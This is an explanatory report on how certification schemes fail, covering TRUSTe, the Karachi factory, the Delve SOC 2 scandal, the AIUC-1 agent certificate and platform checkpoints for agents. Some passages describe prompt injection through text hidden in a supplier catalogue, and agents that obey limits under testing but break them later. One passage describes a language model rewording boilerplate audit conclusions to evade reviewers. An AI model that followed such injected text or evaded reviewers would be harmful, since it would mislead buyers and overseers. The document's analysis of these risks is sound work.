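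The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against TRUSTe in November 2014. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped that check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and said that the missed checks were less than a tenth of those due.

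The FTC's case was about TRUSTe's broken promises, so the agency didn't have to show that any certified site had mistreated its visitors. This made the case easier to bring, but also means a certifier can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If TRUSTe had never mentioned yearly checks, the FTC would have found it harder to argue that skipping them was deceptive.

### The certified factory in Karachi

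On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows were barred. About three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. Declan Walsh and Steven Greenhouse of the *New York Times* traced the certificate that December in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*.

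Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, wrote the standard behind the certificate. A related body accredited RINA, an Italian inspection company, to certify factories against it. A Pakistani firm carried out the inspection for RINA. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain. KiK could point to the audits it had received, RINA to its local partner, and the accreditor to RINA's procedures.

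In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire as part of an extortion attempt. No safety auditor could have been expected to predict arson, but an inspector can check a building's exits by walking through it, and workers need those exits to escape however a fire starts.

One disaster doesn't show how often auditors miss such things. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories in 66 countries to find out what predicts the number of violations an auditor records. Auditors recorded fewer violations when:

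- a member of the team had audited the same factory before;
- the team had less experience or training;
- every member of the team was a man;
- the factory paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

The last result fits the evidence from bond ratings and Gujarat on issuer-pays arrangements. The other results matter for auditor shopping, because a factory could get a gentler audit by asking for last year's auditor again, and the request would sound reasonable since that auditor already knows the building.

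The study counted recorded violations, and nobody went back to the factories to check how many there really were. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence on this point because engineers there remeasured the pollution. Short and colleagues also didn't assign auditors at random. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a returning auditor may find less because the factory fixed last year's problems. The study adjusted for many differences between factories and audits, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

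### SOC 2 and the companies that speed it up

Software companies in the United States usually prove their security to business customers with a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign one. A Type I report covers whether a company's security measures were suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, but companies advertise it with a badge.

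The client writes the description of its own system, and the auditor is supposed to design the tests and reach the conclusions. In recent years dozens of software vendors have entered the process between them. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes how vendors advertise reports in weeks or even hours and refer clients to networks of often small accounting firms. The software can be useful, for example when it pulls evidence directly from a client's systems so that staff don't have to collect screenshots. But Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the journal that the reports from some high-volume firms were all the same apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, so O'Brien had an interest in criticising them. The article appeared in February, a month before one vendor became the centre of a scandal.

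That vendor was Delve, a start-up that raised $32 million in 2025 and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, was worth $300 million. The accusations come from *Delve* (2026), a post by DeepDelver, an anonymous customer who had exchanged information with other customers. The post alleges that Delve gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions. Delve denies this.

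#### What the leaked files contain

Both sides agree that a Delve spreadsheet with links to clients' draft audit reports was publicly accessible in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files. A search found the same sentence, about security software that scans devices, in 493 of them. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) concluded from this that 493 reports were "nearly identical". One shared sentence doesn't establish that, because the reports could differ elsewhere. The sentence could also have come from an ordinary template.

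The sections that auditors are supposed to write are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports in the files list the same four measures as untestable because the relevant event never occurred. That would mean no client had a security incident or a cyber incident, changed the role of a key employee, or lost a customer. If each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer during the period, and the losses were independent, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about 0.5%. The sentence about security incidents is also missing the same verb in all 259 reports. Another measure was that the client had cyber insurance, but the conclusion beside it was about incidents, not whether the client had a policy.

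DeepDelver also found drafts that already included the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system. One client had replaced the standard description with its own detailed one, but its report still contained the same tests and conclusions as the others.

These files were drafts, so an auditor could in principle have done the real work afterwards and rewritten them. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports that clients had published and found that the auditor had added only a signature. The sample is small, and the author has something to gain from blaming Delve. The author admits in the post that their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet about false answers to a customer. Anyone with the files can repeat the text comparisons without trusting the author, but the claims about what Delve's staff knew and intended are much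 harder to check.

#### Delve's answer and the auditors' part

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that auditors supply the report templates, so overlap between reports is expected, and that Delve does not dictate the final text. It calls the pre-filled minutes and policies starting points that customers are responsible for correcting. Delve later accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and choosing screenshots selectively. The Tech (2026) reports that in a video on 3 April, the founders called the affair a cyberattack by a malicious actor, not the work of a whistleblower.

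Delve has also stressed that it has never signed an audit report, according to Infinity Compliance, and compared itself to tax software. This fairly describes who is formally responsible, but it doesn't establish who wrote the conclusions. If auditors supplied templates with the conclusions already filled in, the problem lies with them rather than with Delve.

DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over a six-month period went through two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, an international security standard. It describes both as Indian operations with little more than mailing addresses in the United States. A firm's location is weak evidence of the quality of its audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that, under the AICPA's rules, SOC 2 work is "nonconforming" when the auditor fails to respond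 to each client's particular risks and produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If DeepDelver's account of the final reports is right, the firms that signed them broke professional standards no matter who wrote the template.

Auditor shopping also puts more pressure on auditors when a vendor chooses them for its customers. Suppose an auditor earns $1,500 from each client and a vendor sends it 200 clients a year. The auditor risks losing $1,500 if it fails a client who came directly, but $300,000 a year if it annoys the vendor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists heavy dependence on one vendor's referrals and deadlines set by the vendor among the threats to an auditor's independence. It adds that the auditor must set the examination fee, and that independence may suffer if a vendor controls the fee as part of a package. DeepDelver describes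 haggling over such a package, in which Delve cut its SOC 2 price from $15,000 to $6,000 after the customer mentioned a competitor, and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour security test.

#### Why nobody noticed sooner

Buyers had some chance to catch the problem. DeepDelver says that quite a few large customers never opened the report, but others asked for details, such as the results of a security test that the author's company had never had, and the company lost several deals because of this. The stricter buyers protected themselves but had no reason to warn others, and the company had good reason to stay quiet.

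Delve's clients could publish a "trust page" listing their security measures. DeepDelver alleges that these pages were completely filled in before a client had done any work. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver repeats DeepDelver's count that 321 of 322 such pages listed the same set of measures, a pattern that a buyer looking at only one page would not have noticed.

Peer review, the accounting profession's own check, has the same weakness. Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme must have another firm review their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who opens one SOC 2 file can't tell that a hundred others contain the same text. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that one file is often not enough. When they see warning signs, such as implausibly fast work, they may pull about five reports and compare them. The AICPA also planned,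 from June, to contact review teams early when a firm under review does SOC 2 work.

Comparing reports would catch the kind of copying that DeepDelver describes. This method may not work for long, because a language model can reword the same empty conclusion for every client at almost no cost. Reviewers would then have to check the evidence, for example by asking a client's cloud provider whether a log is genuine.

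#### Where the case stands

The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it in early April 2026. Delve's chief executive apologised for shortcomings during a period of rapid growth and offered customers free new audits. The company also said it was removing some audit firms from its network, according to Tech Daily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Several well-known clients left for competitors. None of this is an admission of fraud, and an investor can drop a company for bad publicity alone.

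The accusations against Delve have reached the courts only indirectly, through one of the lawsuits that followed a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI systems. According to a Business Insider report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, the suit also named Delve and a software company that Delve had certified. A complaint is only one side's account, and in late May Chio, whose own company sells tools for checking suppliers, still described the allegations against Delve as unproven.

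Delve's customers may also have legal problems. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications. For example, a hospital supplier that mishandled patient records may still be liable even if it has a SOC 2 report.

### When the certificate is for an agent

If a payment system blocks every order above $500 unless a manager approves it, an auditor can test the block once and then check that nobody has changed the code, because ordinary software does the same thing each time. The same method works for an AI agent if the limit is in the harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions. It fails if the limit is only an instruction to the model, because the model may follow the instruction during the test and misread it later.

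The auditor then has to estimate how often the agent breaks the rule, which takes far more testing than the 25 items in a typical sample. To be 95% confident that an agent exceeds its limit in fewer than one run in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 test runs with no violations. A computer can complete these runs overnight if someone has built a realistic test and a way to detect violations automatically.

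A new model makes those results out of date. Suppose an auditor tests an agent from January to March and reports in May, and the furniture maker relies on the report at the end of November. If the developer replaces the model every two months, the agent is by then on its fourth model since the testing ended. Each replacement may be better overall but worse at handling spending limits. Developers of ordinary software can usually say which functions an update changed, but a new model may change any of the agent's behaviour.

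In an ordinary audit, the buyer only relies on the certificate, but the buyer of an AI agent can also take it outside the certificate's scope by giving it new permissions. The developer may have earned its certificate with an agent that could read supplier catalogues and draft orders. In June, an employee at the furniture maker connects the agent to the company's bank account to save time. The developer has changed nothing and the auditor made no mistake, but the agent can now lose money in ways that nobody tested, while the developer's website still shows the same badge.

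## The AIUC-1 certificate and the several roles of its owner

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, and a firm whose agent meets it receives a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. That July, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. The investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes models that agents run on.

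In the Karachi and Delve cases, each organisation could point to another that was supposed to have checked. With AIUC-1, by contrast, one company writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Buyers know whom to blame for a bad certificate, but a conflict of interest at that company can affect every stage.

### What the standard asks for

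AIUC attached the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each customer's data separate |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
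| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent using tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

The furniture maker would care most about the reliability domain. It covers limits on what an agent can do with its tools, including caps on transactions, and calls for an outside tester to try at least every three months to make the agent exceed its authority. But human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, and the requirements to flag risky outputs for human review and to let users interrupt the agent are also optional. A purchasing agent could therefore apparently earn the certificate without anyone having to approve its orders.

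AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for agents that speak on the telephone or in apps. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing technology, but two firms with the same certificate may have met different versions of the standard.

The tests simulate attacks and ordinary mistakes. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a supplier's catalogue. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulations. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, points out that this total includes many variants of the same attack, and that a voice agent and an agent that runs code need different tests.

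An agent may face far fewer tests. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its product aIQ Capture had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests covering at least four kinds of failure. If 900 tests were split evenly among four kinds and an agent passed them all, its true failure rate for any one kind could still be as high as about one run in 75, at 95% confidence. That rate would be tolerable for a chatbot straying off topic, but not for an agent with access to a bank account.

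ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company certified under AIUC-1. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, followed in May (Fieldguide, 2026). By November, the accounting software company BlackLine had also been certified (Bramwell, 2026).

### How an agent gets its certificate

The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Schellman was the first audit firm to offer AIUC-1 audits. If the developer of the furniture maker's purchasing agent applied, the work would go roughly as follows:

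1. The developer and the assessors agree which agent to examine. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the developer's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and lists the gaps.
3. AIUC helps the developer close those gaps, which can involve rewriting policies and changing the technical set-up.
4. AIUC tests the agent for invented facts, data leaks, misuse of tools and weakness against attack.
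5. An outside audit firm examines the evidence and reports whether the developer meets the requirements.
6. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.
7. The developer can then buy insurance based on the result.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

Audit firms describe their role in slightly different ways. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British firm BSI limits its role to an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies and processes. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, stresses that the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs. It says the client works with the auditor from the start, including to identify gaps. Identifying gaps is a normal part of an audit, but helping the client fill them is closer to consulting.

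Schellman does not do the consulting and describes itself as an independent assessor only, with "no upselling or conflicts of interest". The same article recommends that clients get both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. This may be sound advice, since the two cover different things, but Schellman also benefits because it sells audits for both.

A certificate goes out of date when a developer changes the model, and the quarterly tests partly solve this problem. A developer that switches models the day after a test can run the new one for three months before AIUC tests it. In the meantime, the standard relies on the developer's own tests and approvals.

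### Who approves the auditors

Accounts differ on who accredits the audit firms. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous reference page on ai-era.pages.dev, lists Schellman as the first AIUC-1 auditor with accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body. If that were right, an organisation outside AIUC would be checking the auditors' work on agents.

It appears to be a mix-up. In its February announcement, Schellman (2026) mentioned ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and called itself the first "authorized" auditor for AIUC-1. BSI's AIUC-1 page lists three outside accreditations, all for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC refers to "AIUC-1-accredited external auditors" and keeps the list of them on its website. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC does the accrediting, and nothing from AIUC or the audit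 firms contradicts this.

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is some evidence that a firm can run a competent audit. But ANAB doesn't approve AIUC-1 audits, and it probably wouldn't act on a buyer's complaint about one.

On 19 October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as reported in Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

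It isn't clear that the AICPA has taken over any of AIUC's roles. Just over two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba (2026) reported that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Sensiba is already an accounting firm, so AIUC-1 evidently still had its own process for approving assessors. The AICPA's peer review would not ordinarily cover AIUC's tests and advice. The arrangement would strengthen AIUC-1 if the AICPA began to approve auditors for it or recheck AIUC's tests, but otherwise AIUC mainly gains the name of a respected partner.

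### What Zeltser and Korman object to

The most serious of the three problems Zeltser raises is the number of roles AIUC combines. He credits the security researcher Zack Korman with the argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to the payment model behind inflated credit ratings.

The conflict is strongest between the third and fourth steps of the process. Suppose AIUC advises the purchasing agent's developer to block prompt injections with a particular filter, and then tests whether the agent resists prompt injections. A failure would reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. Auditors call it self-review when someone judges work they designed, advised on or profit from. The buyer has no way to tell whether AIUC's staff are strict with themselves, though they may well be.

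AIUC argued for stricter separation in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, where it proposed that assurance for high-risk agents should come from a competent function "independent of the development and operation being assessed". An adviser who helped a developer build the missing safeguards would have trouble meeting that definition. AIUC also warned that reliance on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", where many institutions are wrong about the same thing at once. AIUC tests every agent that earns its certificate, so a gap in its tests would affect all of them.

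The submission discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance. Its statement of interest does not mention AIUC's insurance business, although the company's insurance income also depends on how widely institutions adopt such certificates.

Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which tools and data flows the audit covers. AIUC has since proposed to the Financial Stability Board that an agent be defined, roughly, as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. AIUC separately defines the "agentic system" around the agent, which includes the tools, permissions and human oversight.

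This helps with terminology, but a developer could meet both definitions and still submit its safest product. AIUC's advice to banks would do more to solve the problem. AIUC recommends that an assessment record the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and transaction limits, and that a significant change to any of them trigger a new review. If every AIUC-1 certificate came with a public record of this kind, the furniture maker could see that the tested configuration did not include a connection to its bank account.

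The remaining objection is that the client chooses the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC's central role partly helps here. A developer can shop around for a lenient firm to examine its documents but not for lenient technical tests, because AIUC runs them all. Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings offers some theoretical support, since a single rater often served investors better than two competing ones.

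By the time the audit begins, however, AIUC has spent weeks preparing the client and has already tested the agent. An auditor that then finds a serious fault disappoints a paying client and contradicts the organisation that accredited it. There is no evidence that AIUC has punished an auditor for this, but an auditor that depended on AIUC-1 work would have reason to worry that it might.

#### Contributors that hold the certificate

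AIUC wrote the standard with help from companies that it might later certify. Mindgard names Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, UiPath and ElevenLabs among the technical contributors. ElevenLabs was also the first company to be certified and the first to buy the insurance. Makers of voice agents know how voice agents fail, so their advice is useful, but they also have reason to prefer requirements they already meet. The public evidence doesn't establish whether ElevenLabs influenced any requirement that applied to its own product.

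AIUC also has a consortium of security chiefs from large companies, which grew from more than 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250, according to Sensiba. Many of these companies buy agents, and buyers who rely on a certificate have more reason to want it strict. Visitors to the websites TRUSTe certified had no comparable group. The benefit depends on the consortium's power, because AIUC publishes the standard and can decide whether to follow the consortium's advice.

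### Whether insurance losses would punish a lax certificate

AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies an unsafe agent and also insures it, AIUC loses money on the resulting claims. Credit rating agencies did not have to cover investors' losses when bonds they had rated AAA defaulted. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist and Dattani present standards, audits and insurance as parts of one system for building confidence in agents. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began with support from fire insurers, is a precedent.

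The argument is sound for a company that pays the claims itself, but AIUC apparently doesn't, or at least not most of them. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but designs the policies, sets the price and signs up clients on behalf of one, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may receive a bonus when claims are low. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, also describes traditional insurers as backing the policy. The contracts aren't public, so outsiders don't know what share of the losses, if any, AIUC bears.

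#### How large a share would be enough

The following figures are invented. An agent developer offers AIUC $100,000 in fees for certification and testing. The developer would also buy a policy with a $200,000 premium, and AIUC would earn a 15% commission of $30,000 on it. The agent has a serious flaw, so a strict certifier would reject it. Certifying it adds a 4% chance of a $10 million claim, which raises expected claims by $400,000.

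AIUC gains $130,000 from the lax certificate. If it bears a share s of the claims, leniency stops being profitable when

s × $400,000 > $130,000

which means that s must exceed 32.5%.

| AIUC's share of the claims | Expected cost to AIUC | Expected gain from the lax certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $130,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| 32.5% | $130,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $400,000 | −$270,000 |

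A bonus for low claims is a weaker incentive than it sounds. Suppose AIUC receives 10% of the insurer's profit on the whole programme, and that profit is $2 million in a normal year, giving AIUC a bonus of $200,000. A $10 million claim would wipe out the profit and the bonus, but AIUC wouldn't have to contribute to the remaining loss. If the chance of such a claim is 4%, AIUC's expected loss is only $8,000, or 2% of the $400,000 in expected claims. Some contracts carry a loss forward and deduct it from later bonuses, which would raise AIUC's expected loss.

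These calculations leave out AIUC's future business, which could easily be worth more than one client's fees. A large claim on a certified agent would embarrass AIUC, and an insurer that lost money on several such agents might end its partnership with AIUC.

#### The insurer as the stricter judge

The incentive that the founders describe may therefore work better on their partners. In the example with no sharing of claims, the insurer keeps $170,000 of the premium and takes on $400,000 of extra expected claims, so it has good reason to look closely at AIUC's tests, ask for the results and demand changes. Insurers also have experience supervising the agents and brokers who sign up clients for them. If Beazley or another insurer regularly reruns AIUC's tests, the certificate deserves more trust than the criticism suggests. AIUC could make its reply much more convincing by publishing such an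 arrangement.

Legal scholars disagree on how far insurers can regulate their clients. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can act much like regulators. They can charge riskier clients more, set safety conditions, inspect premises and refuse cover, and they sometimes have better information than a government agency. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, are more sceptical, because an insurer can often protect itself more cheaply by raising the price, capping the payout or excluding a danger than by making its clients safer.

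That second view is a particular problem for a pass-or-fail certificate. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* describes AIUC's insurance as "priced on the audit". If an agent passes despite doing badly in some tests, the insurer can charge its developer an extra $50,000 and still make a profit. The furniture maker sees the same badge as on a safer agent and never learns about the higher premium, so insurance may work properly for the insurer even though it gives the buyer no information.

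Insurance also disciplines a certifier only for harms that lead to claims. According to TBPN Digest, the ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers. If a certified company doesn't buy the insurance, no harm its agent causes can lead to a claim under it. When the purchasing agent's mistake hurts the hinge supplier, a liability insurer normally pays only if the developer is legally responsible, and the law on autonomous agents mostly hasn't settled when that is the case. The worst losses in the society domain, which covers cyberattacks and the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear materials, could be many times any policy's limit.

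### How accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers must behave

The table compares the separation of roles in AIUC-1 and in accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

| Task | AIUC-1 | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC | ISO and its sister body IEC |
| Approve the auditor | AIUC | An accreditation body, such as ANAB or UKAS |
| Help the client fix gaps | AIUC | The client's staff or a separate consultant |
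| Attack and test the agent | AIUC | Not part of the scheme |
| Examine policies and records | Audit firm chosen by the client | Certifier chosen by the client |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | The certifier |
| Arrange insurance | AIUC, with outside insurers | Not part of the scheme |

The certifier's audit has two stages. The first covers the documents and design of the management system, and the second examines whether the system works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

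The main impartiality rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. It forbids certifiers to consult on management systems, and it requires that the people who decide on a certificate not be those who carried out the audit. A person who has advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. In 2025 ISO added ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI describes as the first international standard for bodies that audit AI management systems.

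AIUC's help with fixing gaps would break the consultancy rule if AIUC were an accredited certifier under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems. AIUC-1 certifies an agent, which is arguably more like a product, but ISO/IEC 17065, the equivalent standard for product certifiers, also bars them from consulting for their clients. AIUC hasn't broken either rule, because neither applies to a private scheme that doesn't seek accreditation.

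The ISO system also has weaknesses. Clients still choose and pay their certifiers, and accreditors mostly see the certifiers' files. A certifier could also do its work perfectly without testing whether the agent can be tricked into paying a false invoice, which is the kind of test AIUC runs. Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both certificates. There is no technical obstacle to combining AIUC's tests with the ISO rule on consultancy, but AIUC would have to give up its advisory work or let someone else do the testing.

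### What outsiders can check

AIUC is fairly open about its rules. It publishes the requirements, a catalogue of the evidence it accepts, a revision history and the list of auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that helped develop AIUC-1, also lists certified firms in its public registry. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, for example, describes a sales-coaching product and what AIUC-1 certification involves.

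There appear to be no public figures on how many applicants fail, how many certificates AIUC has withdrawn or how many claims its policies have paid. Mindgard found no price list and no published procedure for handling a certified agent that fails a quarterly test. A buyer can ask a developer for its latest quarterly results, as Zeltser recommends, but a developer with bad results may refuse to share them.

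AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that case studies should include an agent that an institution had delayed, restricted or rejected because the evidence was too weak, but it did not submit such a case study itself. An anonymised account of an agent that failed AIUC's tests, and why it failed, would help buyers judge how strict the company is.

They would learn less from a simple pass rate. AIUC helps clients fix their gaps before it tests them, so nearly all of them might pass even if the tests are hard. Results from before the help began and the number of applicants who gave up would be more informative.

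Claims data will also take time to become useful. Suppose 50 insured agents each have a 2% yearly chance of a serious claim if AIUC certifies strictly and a 4% chance if it certifies laxly, and that the claims are independent. The chance of a year with no serious claims is then 36% under strict certification and 13% under lax certification, so one such year would be only weak evidence of strictness. If the agents share a model, a single flaw could produce many claims at once after several years with few or none.

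## Platform owners that set rules for agents competing with their own

Technical checkpoints are harder for a developer to avoid than an AIUC-1 certificate, which it can go without if it decides the certificate isn't worth the money. A checkpoint is a point in a transaction where an agent can't continue unless one company's system lets it through. That company can refuse an agent, slow it down, charge it or demand data, and each choice works as a rule for everyone who needs to pass. Several companies that run checkpoints also sell agents, so they set terms for their own competitors.

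### One order, six checkpoints

Suppose the furniture maker's agent buys 400 hinges through an online marketplace.

| Step | Who typically controls it | What that company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | The supplier of the furniture maker's agent registry, such as Microsoft | Limit which agents the registry supports and what they can use |
| It looks for hinges | A search engine, AI assistant or marketplace | Leave out a supplier or rank its own products first |
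| It opens the website | A traffic filter, such as Cloudflare's | Block the agent or delay it with a test meant for humans |
| It logs in | The marketplace | Reserve accounts for human use |
| It places the order | The marketplace or the company running the checkout | Charge a fee or demand details about the buyer |
| It pays | The card network and the buyer's bank | Insist on registration or decline the payment |

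An operator can hurt a rival without banning it. Suppose an order must pass six checkpoints, and each lets a legitimate agent through 99% of the time, independently of the others. About one order in 17 fails. If one operator lets a rival's agent through only 90% of the time, about one in seven of that agent's orders fails. Customers would conclude that the agent was unreliable. The operator could blame its fraud filter, and might be right, since a filter trained on familiar traffic may block an unfamiliar agent more often without anyone intending it.

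### The main schemes and how open they are

Microsoft is well placed at the first checkpoint because many companies already use it to manage staff accounts. Microsoft (2025) introduced its Agent 365 service as a "control plane" for agents. The service keeps a registry of a company's agents and controls what they can access. Each agent gets its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's account system. The service went on general sale in May 2026, and by mid-November organisations had registered more than 50 million agents, according to Microsoft (2026). It also handles agents from other makers, which compete with Microsoft's own Copilot agents. Although customers choose which agents to admit, Microsoft decides how well the registry works with each maker's product.

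Visa and Mastercard handle payments by agents differently. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a directory of approved agents' public keys. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has approved.

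Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's consent in signed documents called mandates. The furniture maker might sign one allowing its agent to spend up to $600 on 400 hinges. Another mandate records the actual basket, so a bank can later check whether the agent followed its instructions. In January 2026 Google added the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers. It covers the steps from finding a product to handling the order. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had published a similar protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. When OpenAI used it to launch purchases inside ChatGPT, merchants had to apply to take part and paid a fee on completed sales.

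Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began recognising "signed agents" in August 2025. An agent's operator publishes a public key and signs the agent's web requests using an open standard. Cloudflare keeps a list of the agents it recognises, and website owners can set rules for them. Cloudflare also sells tools for building and running agents.

| Scheme | Open to anyone | Dependent on one company |
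|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Little, beyond links to other makers' agents | The registry, the identities and the price |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The specification | Visa's approval of agents |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The related Verifiable Intent framework | Registration and tokens |
| Google's two protocols | The specifications | Entry to Google's search and Gemini assistant |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The specification | Entry to ChatGPT |
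| Cloudflare signed agents | The signing method | Cloudflare's list |

The FIDO Alliance, the industry association that developed passkeys, wants more of these rules to come from shared standards. Passkeys replace passwords and now work across billions of accounts. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs a verifiable identity, limits set by the person it acts for, and a way for that person to withdraw authority at any time. Shikiar thinks no single company should vouch for every agent, and counts Google's payments protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent among the contributions to an open approach. FIDO doesn't run a shop or a card network, but its members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Visa and Mastercard, so companies that operate the checkpoints also help write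 the standards.

### What happened in app stores

Apple has had a similar role in its App Store since 2008. It reviews every app, and for years it took 30% of most digital purchases made inside apps. It also sells music, games and other services that compete with those apps.

In 2020 Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, added its own payment system to avoid Apple's fee. Apple removed the game and Epic sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2021 that Epic had not proved Apple was an illegal monopolist, and accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple to control which apps reach its phones. She also ruled that Apple had broken California law by stopping developers from directing customers to other ways to pay, and ordered Apple to let them do so. An appeals court upheld both rulings in 2023.

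Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged 27% on purchases made through them. A developer paying about 3% more to process cards would save nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on those purchases. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but ruled that a total ban went too far, which left room for Apple to seek a smaller fee. More than five years after Epic sued, the two companies were still arguing over what Apple could charge.

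Apple's music service competes with other music apps on the iPhone. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for preventing those apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions available elsewhere.

The EU's Digital Markets Act lists obligations in advance, so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm to competition in each case. The Act bars the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services above rivals' and from using business customers' private data to compete with them. Apple must also permit other app stores. It may still take security measures against outside apps and stores, but it must justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for continuing to restrict how developers told customers about outside offers, and Apple appealed.

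In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own Gemini. The case is relevant to agents because Android users may want a rival assistant to open apps and act in them as Gemini can.

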